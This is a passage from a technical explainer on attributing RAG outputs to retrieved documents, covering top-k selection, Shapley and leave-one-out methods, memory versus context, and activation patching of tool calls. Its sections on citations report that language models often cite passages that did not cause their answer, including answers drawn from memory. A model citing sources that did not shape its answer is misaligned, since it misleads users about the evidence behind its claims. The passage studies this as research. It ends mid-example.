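Like NMS, top-k retrieval can drop a candidate whose own score has not changed. It is easier to analyse, because a retriever normally scores each document separately and then sorts the scores. An analyst who saves the sorted list can work out which documents would have been retrieved if any one document had been missing.

### From a query to k documents

Many retrievers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text:

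1. Before any query arrives, a neural network called an encoder computes an embedding for every document.
2. When a query arrives, the same encoder or a similar one computes an embedding for it.
3. The retriever measures how similar the query's embedding is to each document's, often by their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the documents by similarity and passes on the top k.
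5. In some systems, a second model called a reranker scores these documents again and passes on only the best few.

A reranker usually reads the query and a document together, which would take too long for a whole collection, so it reorders only a shortlist. In *RankSHAP*, for example, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) retrieved the 100 highest-scoring documents for each query and reordered them with other ranking models, some based on language models. If a RAG system did this and kept the best two, a document would have to reach the top 100 in the first step and the top two in the second. A document that came 101st in the first step would have no reranker score to explain, so an analyst should first find out which step dropped the document.

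### Attributing similarity to pairs of words

Integrated gradients explains a function of one input, but a similarity score compares two. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend the method to models that apply the same encoder to both texts. They attribute the score to pairs of features, one from each text:

Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ × (J_aᵀ J_b)ᵢⱼ × (b − r)ⱼ

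Here a and b are the two inputs in numerical form, and r is a reference input whose similarity to any text is zero. J_a contains the derivatives of the embedding with respect to each feature of a, averaged along the straight line from r to a, and J_b is the equivalent for b. The attributions add up to the similarity score. Summing them over the features that belong to each word gives a table with one number for every pair of words.

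The simplest case is an encoder that just adds up word vectors. Suppose the query is "bridge opened", with vectors (0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), and the document is "bridge inaugurated", with vectors (0.6, 0.1) and (0, 0.6). Each attribution is then the dot product of two word vectors:

| Query word | "bridge" in the document | "inaugurated" in the document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bridge" | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
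| "opened" | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The four numbers add up to the similarity score of 0.84. The table shows that "opened" matters mainly because it matches "inaugurated". Ordinary integrated gradients would give the row totals for the query with the document held fixed. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-sided form, explaining the query and the document separately.

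Real encoders are not additive, so a word's effect depends on its context. In one of Möller and colleagues' examples, the table correctly links "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

The method requires changes to the model. Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every other embedding, use the dot product in place of cosine similarity, and then retrain the model briefly. On a benchmark of human similarity judgements, their best adjusted model had a rank correlation of 85.9 (out of 100), against 87.6 for the best standard model. This is a small loss, but for retrieval the subtraction has another consequence. If x is the query's embedding, y a document's and c the reference's, the new score is

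(x − c)·(y − c) = x·y − x·c − c·y + c·c.

The term c·y differs between documents, so it can change their order. Before using the adjusted model to explain a deployed retriever, an analyst should check that both retrieve the same documents. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a later approximate version works on unmodified models and correlates well enough with the exact one.

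Precision also matters more in retrieval than in judging similarity. For attributions to a model's ninth layer, 50 integration steps left an average error of about 0.005 in the total. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps to bring the error down to 0.002, and the totals for earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. An error of 0.005 is small for a similarity score of 0.80, but it matters when the next document scores 0.79, because it is half the gap between them.

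Showing only the strongest word pairs can also mislead. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the strongest 5% of word pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the word pairs to bring that deviation below 5 points.

### Score, rank, membership and margin

Even a perfect explanation of a score of 0.80 doesn't show why 0.80 was enough. Suppose a retriever passes on the top two of three documents, and each query word adds a fixed amount to each document's score:

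| Document | "bridge" | "opened" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

D and E pass, and F is the first document excluded. An analyst could explain a document's score, its rank, its membership of the top two, or its margin over F. The next table gives the Shapley values of the two query words for each of these targets. With no query words, all three documents score 0, and the calculation breaks the tie by ranking the document being explained last.

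| Target | D: "bridge" | D: "opened" | E: "bridge" | E: "opened" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Places gained | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Membership of the top two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin over F | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The word "bridge" contributes the most to D's score but nothing to D's place in the top two, because it raises both competitors' scores more. The word "opened" raises E's score but lowers its rank. It doesn't change whether E is in the top two, but it almost eliminates E's margin.

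Membership explains why a document reached the language model, and the margin measures how secure its place was. If E's score fell by more than 0.01 and nothing else changed, F would replace it. Unlike rank and membership, the margin changes smoothly, so gradient methods also work on it. However, it keeps F fixed as the competitor, although a different query can change which document is the first excluded. If the query contained only "opened", that document would be E.

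Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *ShaRP*, compute Shapley values for score, rank and top-k membership in rankings of people or institutions. Their method varies the features of the ranked item, while the query words above affect every document's score. To find the value of a group of features, it does the following:

1. Keep the item's own values for those features and take the rest from another item in the data.
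2. Put this hybrid in the original item's place, leave all the competitors unchanged, and sort again.
3. Record the hybrid's score, its rank, or whether it is in the top k.
4. Average the results over the other items.

In retrieval, this would suit a web page owner who wants to know which of the page's features got it into the results.

In one example, a formula ranks eight college applicants, giving grades and test scores a weight of 0.4 each and the essay 0.2. Ranking the applicants by essay alone produces the same top four in the same order, because essay marks separate these applicants better than grades or test scores do.

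Pliatsika and colleagues examined a real ranking of 189 US computer science departments by publications in four areas. Texas A&M came 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, while theory counted against it. Systems research contributed most to its rank, raising it about 21 places relative to the middle of the list, followed by AI with 20, interdisciplinary research with 19 and theory with 2. The first three figures are close, so the change in their order is less striking than theory's change from a negative to a positive contribution. The researchers explain that a few very high scores pull up the average score. More than 70% of departments fall below it, so their features can easily look like weaknesses, whereas outliers don't affect the average rank.

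They also explain why one item ranks above another by using the second item as the baseline. Georgia Tech ranked fifth, just ahead of Stanford, because its higher value in systems outweighed its lower values in every other area. A retrieval analyst could likewise use the first excluded document as the baseline.

A document's rank is often easier to explain exactly than its membership in the top k. Its rank is one plus the number of documents that score higher, so its average rank under random changes is one plus the sum of each competitor's probability of scoring higher. Membership depends on all the competitors jointly. In *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues (2026) study attributions to the weights in a ranking formula. They show that when scores are weighted sums of modest whole numbers, attributions for an item's position can be computed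 in polynomial time. For top-k membership, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Sampling can still approximate both.

### Explaining a whole ordering

Chowdhury and colleagues explain the quality of a whole ranking, measured by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard score for search results. To compute it, they divide each document's relevance by log₂(j + 1), where j is its position in the ranking, add up the results, and divide the sum by the highest value any ordering could reach. Their method, RankSHAP, removes words from the query and the documents, ranks the documents again, and computes each word's Shapley value for the NDCG.

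Without human relevance labels, the method can use the ranker's own scores instead. The original order then has an NDCG of 1 by definition, so the attributions show which words keep the documents in that order but don't measure whether the order is good.

One test of attribution methods such as RankSHAP gives each document the sum of its words' attributions, sorts the documents by these sums, and compares the result with the original order using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For a ranker based on the language model BERT and ten web passages per query, RankSHAP reached 0.59, compared with 0.45 for the next best method and 0.12 for random attributions. With 100 passages, RankSHAP's score fell to 0.39. In a study with 30 participants, people who saw RankSHAP's attributions reordered five passages with a tau of 0.56, only slightly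 better than the 0.52 for the next best method, while random attributions gave 0.23.

These results support using RankSHAP to explain an ordering, but RankSHAP is a poor guide to which documents a language model receives. In the example, swapping E and F would lower the NDCG based on the original scores only from 1 to 0.9992, because the two scores are so close, yet the model would read F instead of E. Swapping D and E would lower the NDCG more, but the model would still read the same two documents.

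### Removing a document from the prompt or the collection

Suppose D and F both give the year in which the bridge opened, E does not, and the language model can answer only if it reads the year. The effect of removing a document depends on where the analyst removes it:

| Document removed | From the prompt | From the collection |
|---|---|---|
| D | Model reads E and fails | Model reads E and F and answers |
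| E | Model reads D and answers | Model reads D and F and answers |
| F | No change, since F was not in the prompt | No change |

Removing a document from the prompt keeps the selection fixed, while removing it from the collection re-runs the selection. The model relied on document D, but the system can do without it because document F moves up to take its place when D is removed from the collection.

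Removing a document from the collection can also change the answer when that document played no part in it. If F gave a wrong year, removing E from the prompt would still change nothing, but removing E from the collection would let F take its place and give the model two conflicting dates. Tidying the collection by deleting documents the model never seems to use could therefore cause errors.

Editing a document can have a different effect from removing it. If someone changes the year in D to a wrong one and D's score stays at 0.82, D is still retrieved and F is still excluded, so the model receives only the wrong year. Removing D therefore doesn't show how much damage an error in D could do.

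With a single retrieval step, removing documents from the collection takes little computation, because deleting one document leaves the other scores unchanged. To test the removal of up to m documents, an analyst needs only the first k + m entries of the sorted list. But if the retriever passes 100 documents to a reranker that keeps two, deleting D also lets the 101st document into the reranker, where it might score higher than F. A reranker that reads several candidates together may also change its scores for the rest. In an agent that searches repeatedly, a missing document can change later queries too.

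### Importance across a collection

Testing one removal at a time works poorly for a large collection in which many documents can replace one another. Lyu, Grafberger and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Data Importance Learning*, consider random collections instead. They give each document i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that the collection contains it. If U(S) is the system's performance on a set of test questions with collection S, its average performance is

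Ũ(w) = Σ over S of U(S) × (product of wᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − wᵢ for i not in S).

This function is called the multilinear extension of U. Every term uses the real top-k step, and only the probabilities change smoothly, so the function has useful gradients without a soft substitute for retrieval. Its derivative with respect to wᵢ is the average gain from adding document i to a random collection of the others. If all documents share one weight, the average of this derivative as that weight goes from 0 to 1 is document i's Shapley value.

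With M documents, the sum has 2ᴹ terms. Lyu and colleagues avoid computing them all by assuming that the utility is additive:

U(S) = (1/K) × (sum of u(d) over the top K documents in S)

where K is the number of documents retrieved and u(d) is the value of the answer that the language model gives when it reads only document d. When document i enters the top K, there are only two possibilities:

- If the collection has fewer than K other documents, i fills an empty place and the utility rises by u(i)/K.
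- If it has at least K others, i pushes out the document in last place, and the utility changes by (u(i) − u(the document pushed out))/K.

The program therefore needs only the probability that a place is empty and the probabilities of the possible values of the document pushed out, not a record of which other documents are present. It can compute these probabilities in polynomial time by working through the sorted list. If every weight stays above a fixed minimum, documents far down the list almost never reach the top K, so the program can ignore them with little error.

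In the example, K is 2, u is 1 for D and F and 0 for E, and suppose each weight is ½. The chance that at most one of the other two documents is present is ¾. D adds ½ in that case and nothing when both are present, because it then pushes out F, which is just as good. Its derivative is therefore ¾ × ½ = 0.375. F has the same derivative, because it adds ½ when a place is empty and cannot enter otherwise. E adds nothing when it fills an empty place, but when D and F are both present, which has probability ¼, it pushes out F and lowers the utility by ½. Its derivative is therefore −¼ × ½ = −0.125. Gradient ascent on the weights favours D and F and gradually removes E.

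Lyu and colleagues tested this on questions about 70 kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. For each question, the Bing search engine supplied 50 web pages, and GPT-JT, a 6-billion-parameter language model, wrote a separate answer from each page. The system then took a majority vote among the top ten pages' answers. The researchers learned one weight for each website on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. They used the weights either to include pages at random or to remove websites below a cut-off. For comparison, the leave-one-out method removes websites according to how accuracy changes when each one is missing.

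| Websites used | Original pages | 40% of pages corrupted | Generated pages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.3% | 27.0% | 38.2% |
| Leave-one-out removal | 35.8% | 31.1% | 39.9% |
| Random inclusion by learned weight | 38.0% | 33.0% | 41.0% |
| Removal by learned weight | 39.2% | 33.5% | 41.8% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower figures, 36.9% and 37.7%, for the last two results with the original pages. Without retrieval, GPT-JT answered 21.4% correctly, and GPT-3.5, which has about 30 times as many parameters, answered 33.9%. Removing pages by learned weight discarded 71.5% of the original pages on average. With corrupted pages, it restored accuracy to the level of the clean collection. It consistently outperformed leave-one-out, which is good evidence that averaging over many collections measures a source's importance better than deleting one source from the full collection.

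One update of the weights took 6.3 seconds on an ordinary four-core laptop for a synthetic collection of 100 million entries. That time excludes generating an answer from each page, which a real system would have to do once in advance.

The learned weights measure how useful a website is for one kind of question, given this retriever and this K. They do not explain individual answers. They are also learned to increase the share of correct answers among the top ten, while the system's final output depends on a vote. If six of the ten pages already give the right answer, correcting the other four raises the share but does not change the result of the vote. The improvement in the table shows that the share was still a useful proxy.

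### When documents are read together

Most RAG systems put all the retrieved documents into one prompt, so the utility is usually not additive. In the earlier example of a bridge's designer and the designer's birthplace, each document may be worth 0 alone, so the additive formula gives the pair 0, even though the two together answer the question and are worth 1. The formula can also overvalue duplicates, because it counts a second copy of a fact in full when that copy may add nothing.

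Retrieval scores have the same problem with duplicates. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, point out that relevance scores are computed for each document in isolation and therefore reward redundant copies. They studied summaries that were each based on eight retrieved Amazon product reviews. Credit divided in proportion to relevance differed from the Shapley values by more than 30% on average, and credit divided equally differed by more than 150%.

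For a non-additive utility, Lyu and colleagues propose sampling random collections of documents and measuring how much the utility changes when each document is added. The number of samples per document and question is (2/ε²) × ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of questions, ε is the allowed error and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 questions, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, each document needs about 2,100 samples per question. Each sample requires one answer with the document and one without it, so ten documents per question would require about 42 million answers, or fewer if answers to repeated prompts are reused. Their experiments use only the additive version.

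Another option is to treat the utility as a sum of maxima. Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe a method called MaxShapley that does this to compute attributions in polynomial time. If each maximum is the value of the best document for one part of the answer, a second copy of a document adds nothing. But two documents that are useful only together would still get no credit.

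## From retrieved documents to the answer

Once a retriever has chosen documents, an analyst can ask which of them the language model relied on for its answer. Methods for answering this question hold the selection fixed, but they also have to account for facts the model learned during training, which are another source for its answer.

An analyst can let the model write a new answer after each change and check whether it is still correct. The alternative is to keep the original answer and compute its probability under the changed prompt. For a question q, an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … and a set of documents S, the measure is

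v(S) = log p(y | q, S) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | q, S, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁).

This takes one forward pass (a single run of the network over the text) and detects changes too small to alter the answer. But it holds the model's earlier tokens fixed. The first word of a name may be enough for the model to predict the rest, as with the Hemingway titles in the original RAG paper, so the documents' measured effect on the later words is small.

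### Scoring the documents in a prompt

Leave-one-out removes each document in turn and records how far the measure falls:

effect of document i = v(all documents) − v(all except i).

For k documents this needs k + 1 forward passes.

ContextCite, introduced in 2024, removes random groups of documents or other parts of the prompt and fits a linear formula to the results:

v(S) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight wᵢ is that part's score. The fit is sparse, meaning it favours solutions with most weights at zero, on the assumption that an answer depends on only a few parts. It requires 32 to 256 forward passes per claim, according to *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026).

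Computing exact Shapley values for k documents requires 2ᵏ passes. Randl and colleagues use at most 10k passes and estimate the values with KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear formula to a sample of groups. To make the estimates more accurate, they pair each group with the documents it leaves out, repeat the fit on 200 random selections from the stored results, and average the estimates. Refitting needs no further calls to the language model. In tests with five documents, the averages were closer to the exact values than estimates from a single fit.

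| Method | Forward passes for 10 documents |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 100 |
| Shapley values, exact | 1,024 |

### Why leave-one-out misses redundant evidence

Suppose a model answers correctly from memory with probability m. Suppose also that n retrieved documents state the fact, and that each gives the model an independent chance r of picking it up. Real models need not behave this way, but the idealisation makes the problem easy to see. The probability of a correct answer is

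P(n) = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)ⁿ,

and removing one document lowers it by

P(n) − P(n − 1) = (1 − m) × r × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹.

Every extra copy multiplies the leave-one-out effect by 1 − r. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.9, that is a factor of ten:

| Documents stating the fact | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
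| 3 | 0.0072 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

With three copies, leave-one-out suggests that no document matters, although the three together raise the probability from 0.2 to almost 1. Shapley values and a linear fit over random removals both avoid this problem. With two copies and all four combinations in the sample, the linear fit gives each document a weight of 0.40, before the sparsity penalty shrinks the weights.

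The factor 1 − m means that memory acts like an extra copy that the analyst cannot remove. If the model already answers correctly 95% of the time, even a single document has an effect of only 0.045. Shapley values over the documents do not help, because memory is present in every group.

Leave-one-out makes the opposite error when a correct answer depends on having two documents together. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise, removing either one lowers it by 0.8, so the two effects add up to twice the actual gain. Removing both documents at once distinguishes the two cases, because the joint loss is larger than the sum of the single losses when the documents can substitute for each other and smaller when the answer depends on having both.

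### Removing, replacing and duplicating documents

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) applied three interventions to retrieved passages, using questions that require facts from more than one article. A keyword-based retriever supplied five passages for each question. The researchers chose one, preferably a passage that the model said it had used and that came from an article known to contain a needed fact. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that lacked the fact, or added a second copy, and had the model answer again.

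| Correct answers | HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 58.5% | 54% | 69% |
| Target removed | 28.5% | 39% | 48% |
| Target replaced | 27.0% | 37% | 49% |
| Target duplicated | 58.5% | 51% | 67% |

The first column covers 200 questions and the other two cover 100 each. Replacing a passage keeps the total at five and had a similar effect to removing it, which suggests that removal did harm mainly through the lost evidence, not by shortening the prompt. In a separate control on HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the questions correctly without any passages, so losing one well-chosen passage removed most of the benefit of retrieval.

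Jain and Vedam also had the model list the passages it had used and state its confidence. They combined changes in the list, the answer and the confidence into a divergence score between 0 and 1. For Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA, duplication produced an average divergence of 0.07, compared with 0.63 for removal. They conclude that a duplicate can alter the model's behaviour even when the answer stays correct. That is plausible, but the score can never be negative, so any variation raises the average. In a test on 60 questions, divergence was higher with the copy at the front of the prompt (0.086) than at the end (0.045).

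They then took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages, and removed each passage separately and both together. They measured the drop in F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Removing the first passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the second lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

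These averages overstate the interaction. On a typical question, one of the two passages accounted for most of the effect, but which one varied, so the average effect of removing either one alone was low. On average, the effect of removing both was only 0.046 larger than that of the more damaging single removal for the same question.

The two passages interacted on 10 of the 51 questions, where removing both did more harm than removing either one alone. On seven of these, only removing both did any harm. Jain and Vedam call these pairs complementary, but this pattern indicates redundant evidence, in which either passage is enough. An analyst using only leave-one-out would have scored both passages at zero on those seven questions.

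### Does the model use the top-ranked document?

A document can rank first in retrieval and contribute little to the answer. Randl and colleagues compared the two rankings for two retrievers, three language models and three datasets. Each prompt contained the ten highest-ranked documents in order. The researchers ranked the same documents by their Shapley values for the generated answer and counted how often the retriever's first choice fell outside the top three. They call this "wasted retrieval", and its rate ranged from 16.0% to 77.5%. Both extremes came from the retriever DRAGON:

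| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 77.5% | 72.0% | 40.5% |
| TREC CAsT | 40.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| QAMPARI | 23.0% | 16.0% | 41.0% |

If the two rankings were unrelated, the first choice in one would fall outside the top three of ten in the other 70% of the time. On PopQA, Llama's and Qwen's use of the documents was therefore almost unrelated to the documents' rank, while on QAMPARI the agreement was strong.

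The model did not necessarily ignore the document in every one of these cases. The Shapley values were nearly binary, with a few documents well above the rest, so the order among the others is mostly noise. If four documents state the same fact, they can share the credit almost equally, and any of them can rank fourth. The model may also have been right not to use a first choice that did not contain the answer. The rate measures disagreement between two components, and further tests are needed to find out which one was wrong.

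Randl and colleagues also propose a single measure of agreement, WARG. A document counts as used if its share of the positive credit exceeds 1.5/k, which is 15% for ten documents. WARG is the average retrieval score of the used documents minus that of the unused ones, divided by the largest value this difference could have for the same number of used documents. Suppose four documents have retrieval scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the model uses only the second. The difference is 0.8 − 0.67 = 0.13. The largest possible difference with one used document is 0.9 − 0.63 = 0.27, when the model uses only the first, so WARG is 0.5.

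Another experiment mixed five retrieved documents with five random ones and scored them by their position in the prompt. WARG was between 0.40 and 0.76 when the retrieved documents came first and between −0.15 and −0.49 when they came last, so the models tended to use the retrieved documents wherever they appeared. With ten retrieved documents in shuffled order, WARG was mostly close to zero, so position alone had little influence in these short prompts.

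### Memory as a second source

A correct answer that matches a retrieved document may still have come from the model's memory, because either source can produce the same words. This is another case of overdetermination, with one of the two causes hidden inside the model.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of memory in a model's internal activations. They ran nine models with and without a passage in the prompt and trained a classifier on the differences. The classifier separated passages labelled as training data from other passages with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based only on the passage's probability reached at most 0.60.

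Yu and colleagues stress that this detects whether the model saw a passage in training, and does not identify the source of an individual answer. Even the detection result is uncertain, because the models date from 2024 and may well have trained on both the Wikipedia passages labelled as training data (from before March 2017) and those labelled as unseen (from after February 2018). If so, the classifier would partly be detecting the age of the text. The signal also collapsed on a second benchmark, MIMIR.

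### Citations and the 57% figure

Many RAG systems ask the model to cite its sources, but these citations may not show which documents influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. If a model recalls from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that agrees, its citation is correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

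Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense, and later papers often repeat the figure without its conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), for example, applies it to current RAG systems in general. According to Abbas and colleagues, Wallat and colleagues took a statement that one large commercial model had already written, inserted it into a passage that gave no evidence for it, and checked whether the model cited that passage. The rates ranged from 12% to 57%, and the highest came from an adversarial condition designed to provoke the behaviour. The figure is good evidence that matching words can attract a citation, but it is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

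### Changing a fact in the documents

Abbas and colleagues measured how often answers come from memory by editing the documents instead of removing them:

1. Ask a question with the five highest-ranked passages and record the answer.
2. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
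4. Ask again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages. If it repeats the original value, it used its memory.

The results exclude cases in which the model gave neither value. The table covers 800 questions from the ASQA dataset. Between 417 and 498 of these had a clear outcome, depending on the model.

| Model | Answers from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
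| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The models with 3 billion or more parameters cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. The answers from memory gave the original value, which the edit had removed from every passage, so the cited passages could not contain those answers.

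The rates depend heavily on the details of the edit. In an earlier version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a title. That version gave 18.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, more than twice the corrected figure. The rate for the same model was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. It is sensible for a model to reject an absurd date, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test is better described as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence.

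In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model answered with the false value but also included the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong. The table counts these answers as based on the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The test shows whether the model follows its memory or the passages when they disagree, but not which one produced the original answer, when they agreed. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without any passages in 220 cases, and in 191 of these it followed the edited passage. In those 191 cases, either source could have produced the first answer, so the model's use of the passages is certain only for the second run.

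### Detecting answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues then asked whether methods that need less computation could identify the answers their test had traced to memory. An area under the ROC curve of 0.5 again means chance performance.

| Method | Average over six models |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed value when the passages are removed | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
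| Leave-one-out, largest effect | 0.61 |
| Entailment check | 0.51 |

ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5 7B, the only model it was tested on. Removal methods do poorly because a small effect has several possible explanations. Another passage may state the same fact, or the model may have memorized it. The edit makes the sources disagree, whereas removing a passage only withdraws its evidence.

The entailment check uses a separate model to judge whether a passage supports the statement. In Abbas and colleagues' data, none of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5 7B gave from memory cited a passage containing the stated value, yet the checker gave these answers higher support scores, on average, than the answers based on the passages. It did not detect that the numbers differed. This is a simpler problem than the one Abbas and colleagues use to explain the check's failure, which is that a model answering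 from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. A better checker might catch the mismatched numbers, but it still would not help when the passage agrees with memory.

Even the best method mostly detects which claims the model could have produced without the passages. In the edit test, 13.2% of the claims that Qwen2.5 7B could produce without them came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the others. When only the first group was scored, the method's score dropped to 0.65. The method is also too imprecise to flag doubtful citations for readers. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging helps only if more than half of the flags are right, and the best result on any model was 45%.

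### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to study the decision inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. For example, the relevant document might say that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

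After the answer, the model either opens a citation with a square bracket or ends the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the margin between the scores of these two tokens. They expressed the effect of each patch as

(patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated),

where each term is the margin in that run. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for citing.

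No single component controlled the decision. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head usually recovered only 10% to 30%. A behaviour that needs several components at once should produce this pattern.

Part of the mechanism seems to match names. The word "Uganda" in the question is the same in both runs, but patching the activation at that word could restore or break the citation. That activation appears to encode that the name also occurred in the document. The activation at the answer was not among those with the largest effect on the citation, which suggests that citing happens partly in parallel with answering.

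Scaling the components supports this. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and had a negligible effect on the answers. Weakening a different set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, where a correct citation must name exactly the required documents, strengthening the components raised the success rate only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

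These experiments show that the model can cite without depending strongly on how it arrived at the answer. They are weaker evidence that it cites merely because the names match. The unrelated sentence contains neither the name in the question nor the answer, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a useful test.

### An impossibility argument for long pipelines

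Some systems retrieve and generate several times before they give a final answer, and Guo argues that no attribution method can be reliable for all of them. The proof constructs a pipeline with k stages, each of which works as follows:

1. A retriever supplies documents and a generator writes a claim.
2. With probability ε the claim comes from memory, and otherwise it comes from the documents.
3. On the chosen inputs, both routes produce every possible claim with the same probability.

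The correct attribution links a claim to the documents only if it came from them. Because of the third condition, the claims themselves reveal nothing about the route. If ε is below one half, the best guess is always "documents", which is wrong with probability ε. If the stages are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 0.1, this is 19% for two stages, 34% for four and 65% for ten.

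Guo states the theorem for the fraction of wrong links, but the argument does not support that version. A method that credits the documents at every stage gets 10% of the links wrong on average when ε = 0.1, whether the pipeline has two stages or ten. Longer pipelines make it harder to get the whole chain right, but the argument does not show that each link is harder to attribute.

The result also depends on the third condition, which can hold when the documents repeat what the model already remembers. It fails when they contain private records or describe events from after the model's training, because the model's memory would then produce different claims. Guo presents the theorem as a worst case and accepts that attribution can be much more accurate in real pipelines.

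According to the theorem, access to the model's weights and activations does not help. The proof of this claim assumes that the two routes share internal components so closely that the activations reveal almost nothing. It mentions a counting argument for this assumption but does not work it out, so whether internal methods could tell the routes apart remains open.

The proof also doesn't cover edited documents. Suppose the document and memory routes both produce "1932", and the analyst changes the year in the documents to 1947. The document route now gives 1947 and the memory route still gives 1932, so the edit distinguishes the two routes, which removal could not do. However, each stage chooses its route at random, so a new run may choose differently from the original. Repeated edits can therefore estimate how often the pipeline uses memory, but to learn which route the original run took,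 the analyst would have to repeat that run with the same random draws.

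## Tool calls and the reach of activation patching

A RAG system often retrieves once, before the language model starts to write, while a tool-using agent decides at every step whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. The language model makes these choices itself, so an analyst can use activation patching to look for their causes inside the network. Patching works well until the system picks a token, but becomes much harder after that.

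### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent with a search tool when a bridge opened.

1. The scaffold combines its instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the required format and the question into one prompt.
2. The model runs a forward pass over this text, which produces activations at every layer and token position.
3. At the last position, the network outputs a logit for every possible next token. Logits are raw scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities.
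4. The system picks a token, either the likeliest one (greedy decoding) or a random draw, and appends it to the text. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the call is complete.
5. The scaffold parses the text into a tool name and arguments, here "search" and "bridge opening year".
6. An external program runs the search.
7. The scaffold appends the result to the text, and the model starts a new forward pass.

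Gradients pass through steps 2 and 3 but stop at step 4, as they do at any argmax or random draw. Steps 5 and 6 run in ordinary software outside the network. Gradients are available again in step 7, so an analyst can use them to measure how each word of the search result affects the next action, but no gradient connects the result to the query that produced it.

Stored activations from two runs remain comparable while their tokens line up. If two prompts differ in one word and otherwise match token by token, an analyst can swap activations between them at any position. Once the model has generated different tokens in the two runs, position 412, for example, may hold part of a search query in one and part of a final answer in the other. Swapping activations there would mix many differences at once.

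### A patch near a decision

Suppose the next token is either "search", with a logit of 2.0, or "answer", with a logit of 1.5, and every other token is negligible. An analyst patches a component, and the patch raises the logit of "answer":

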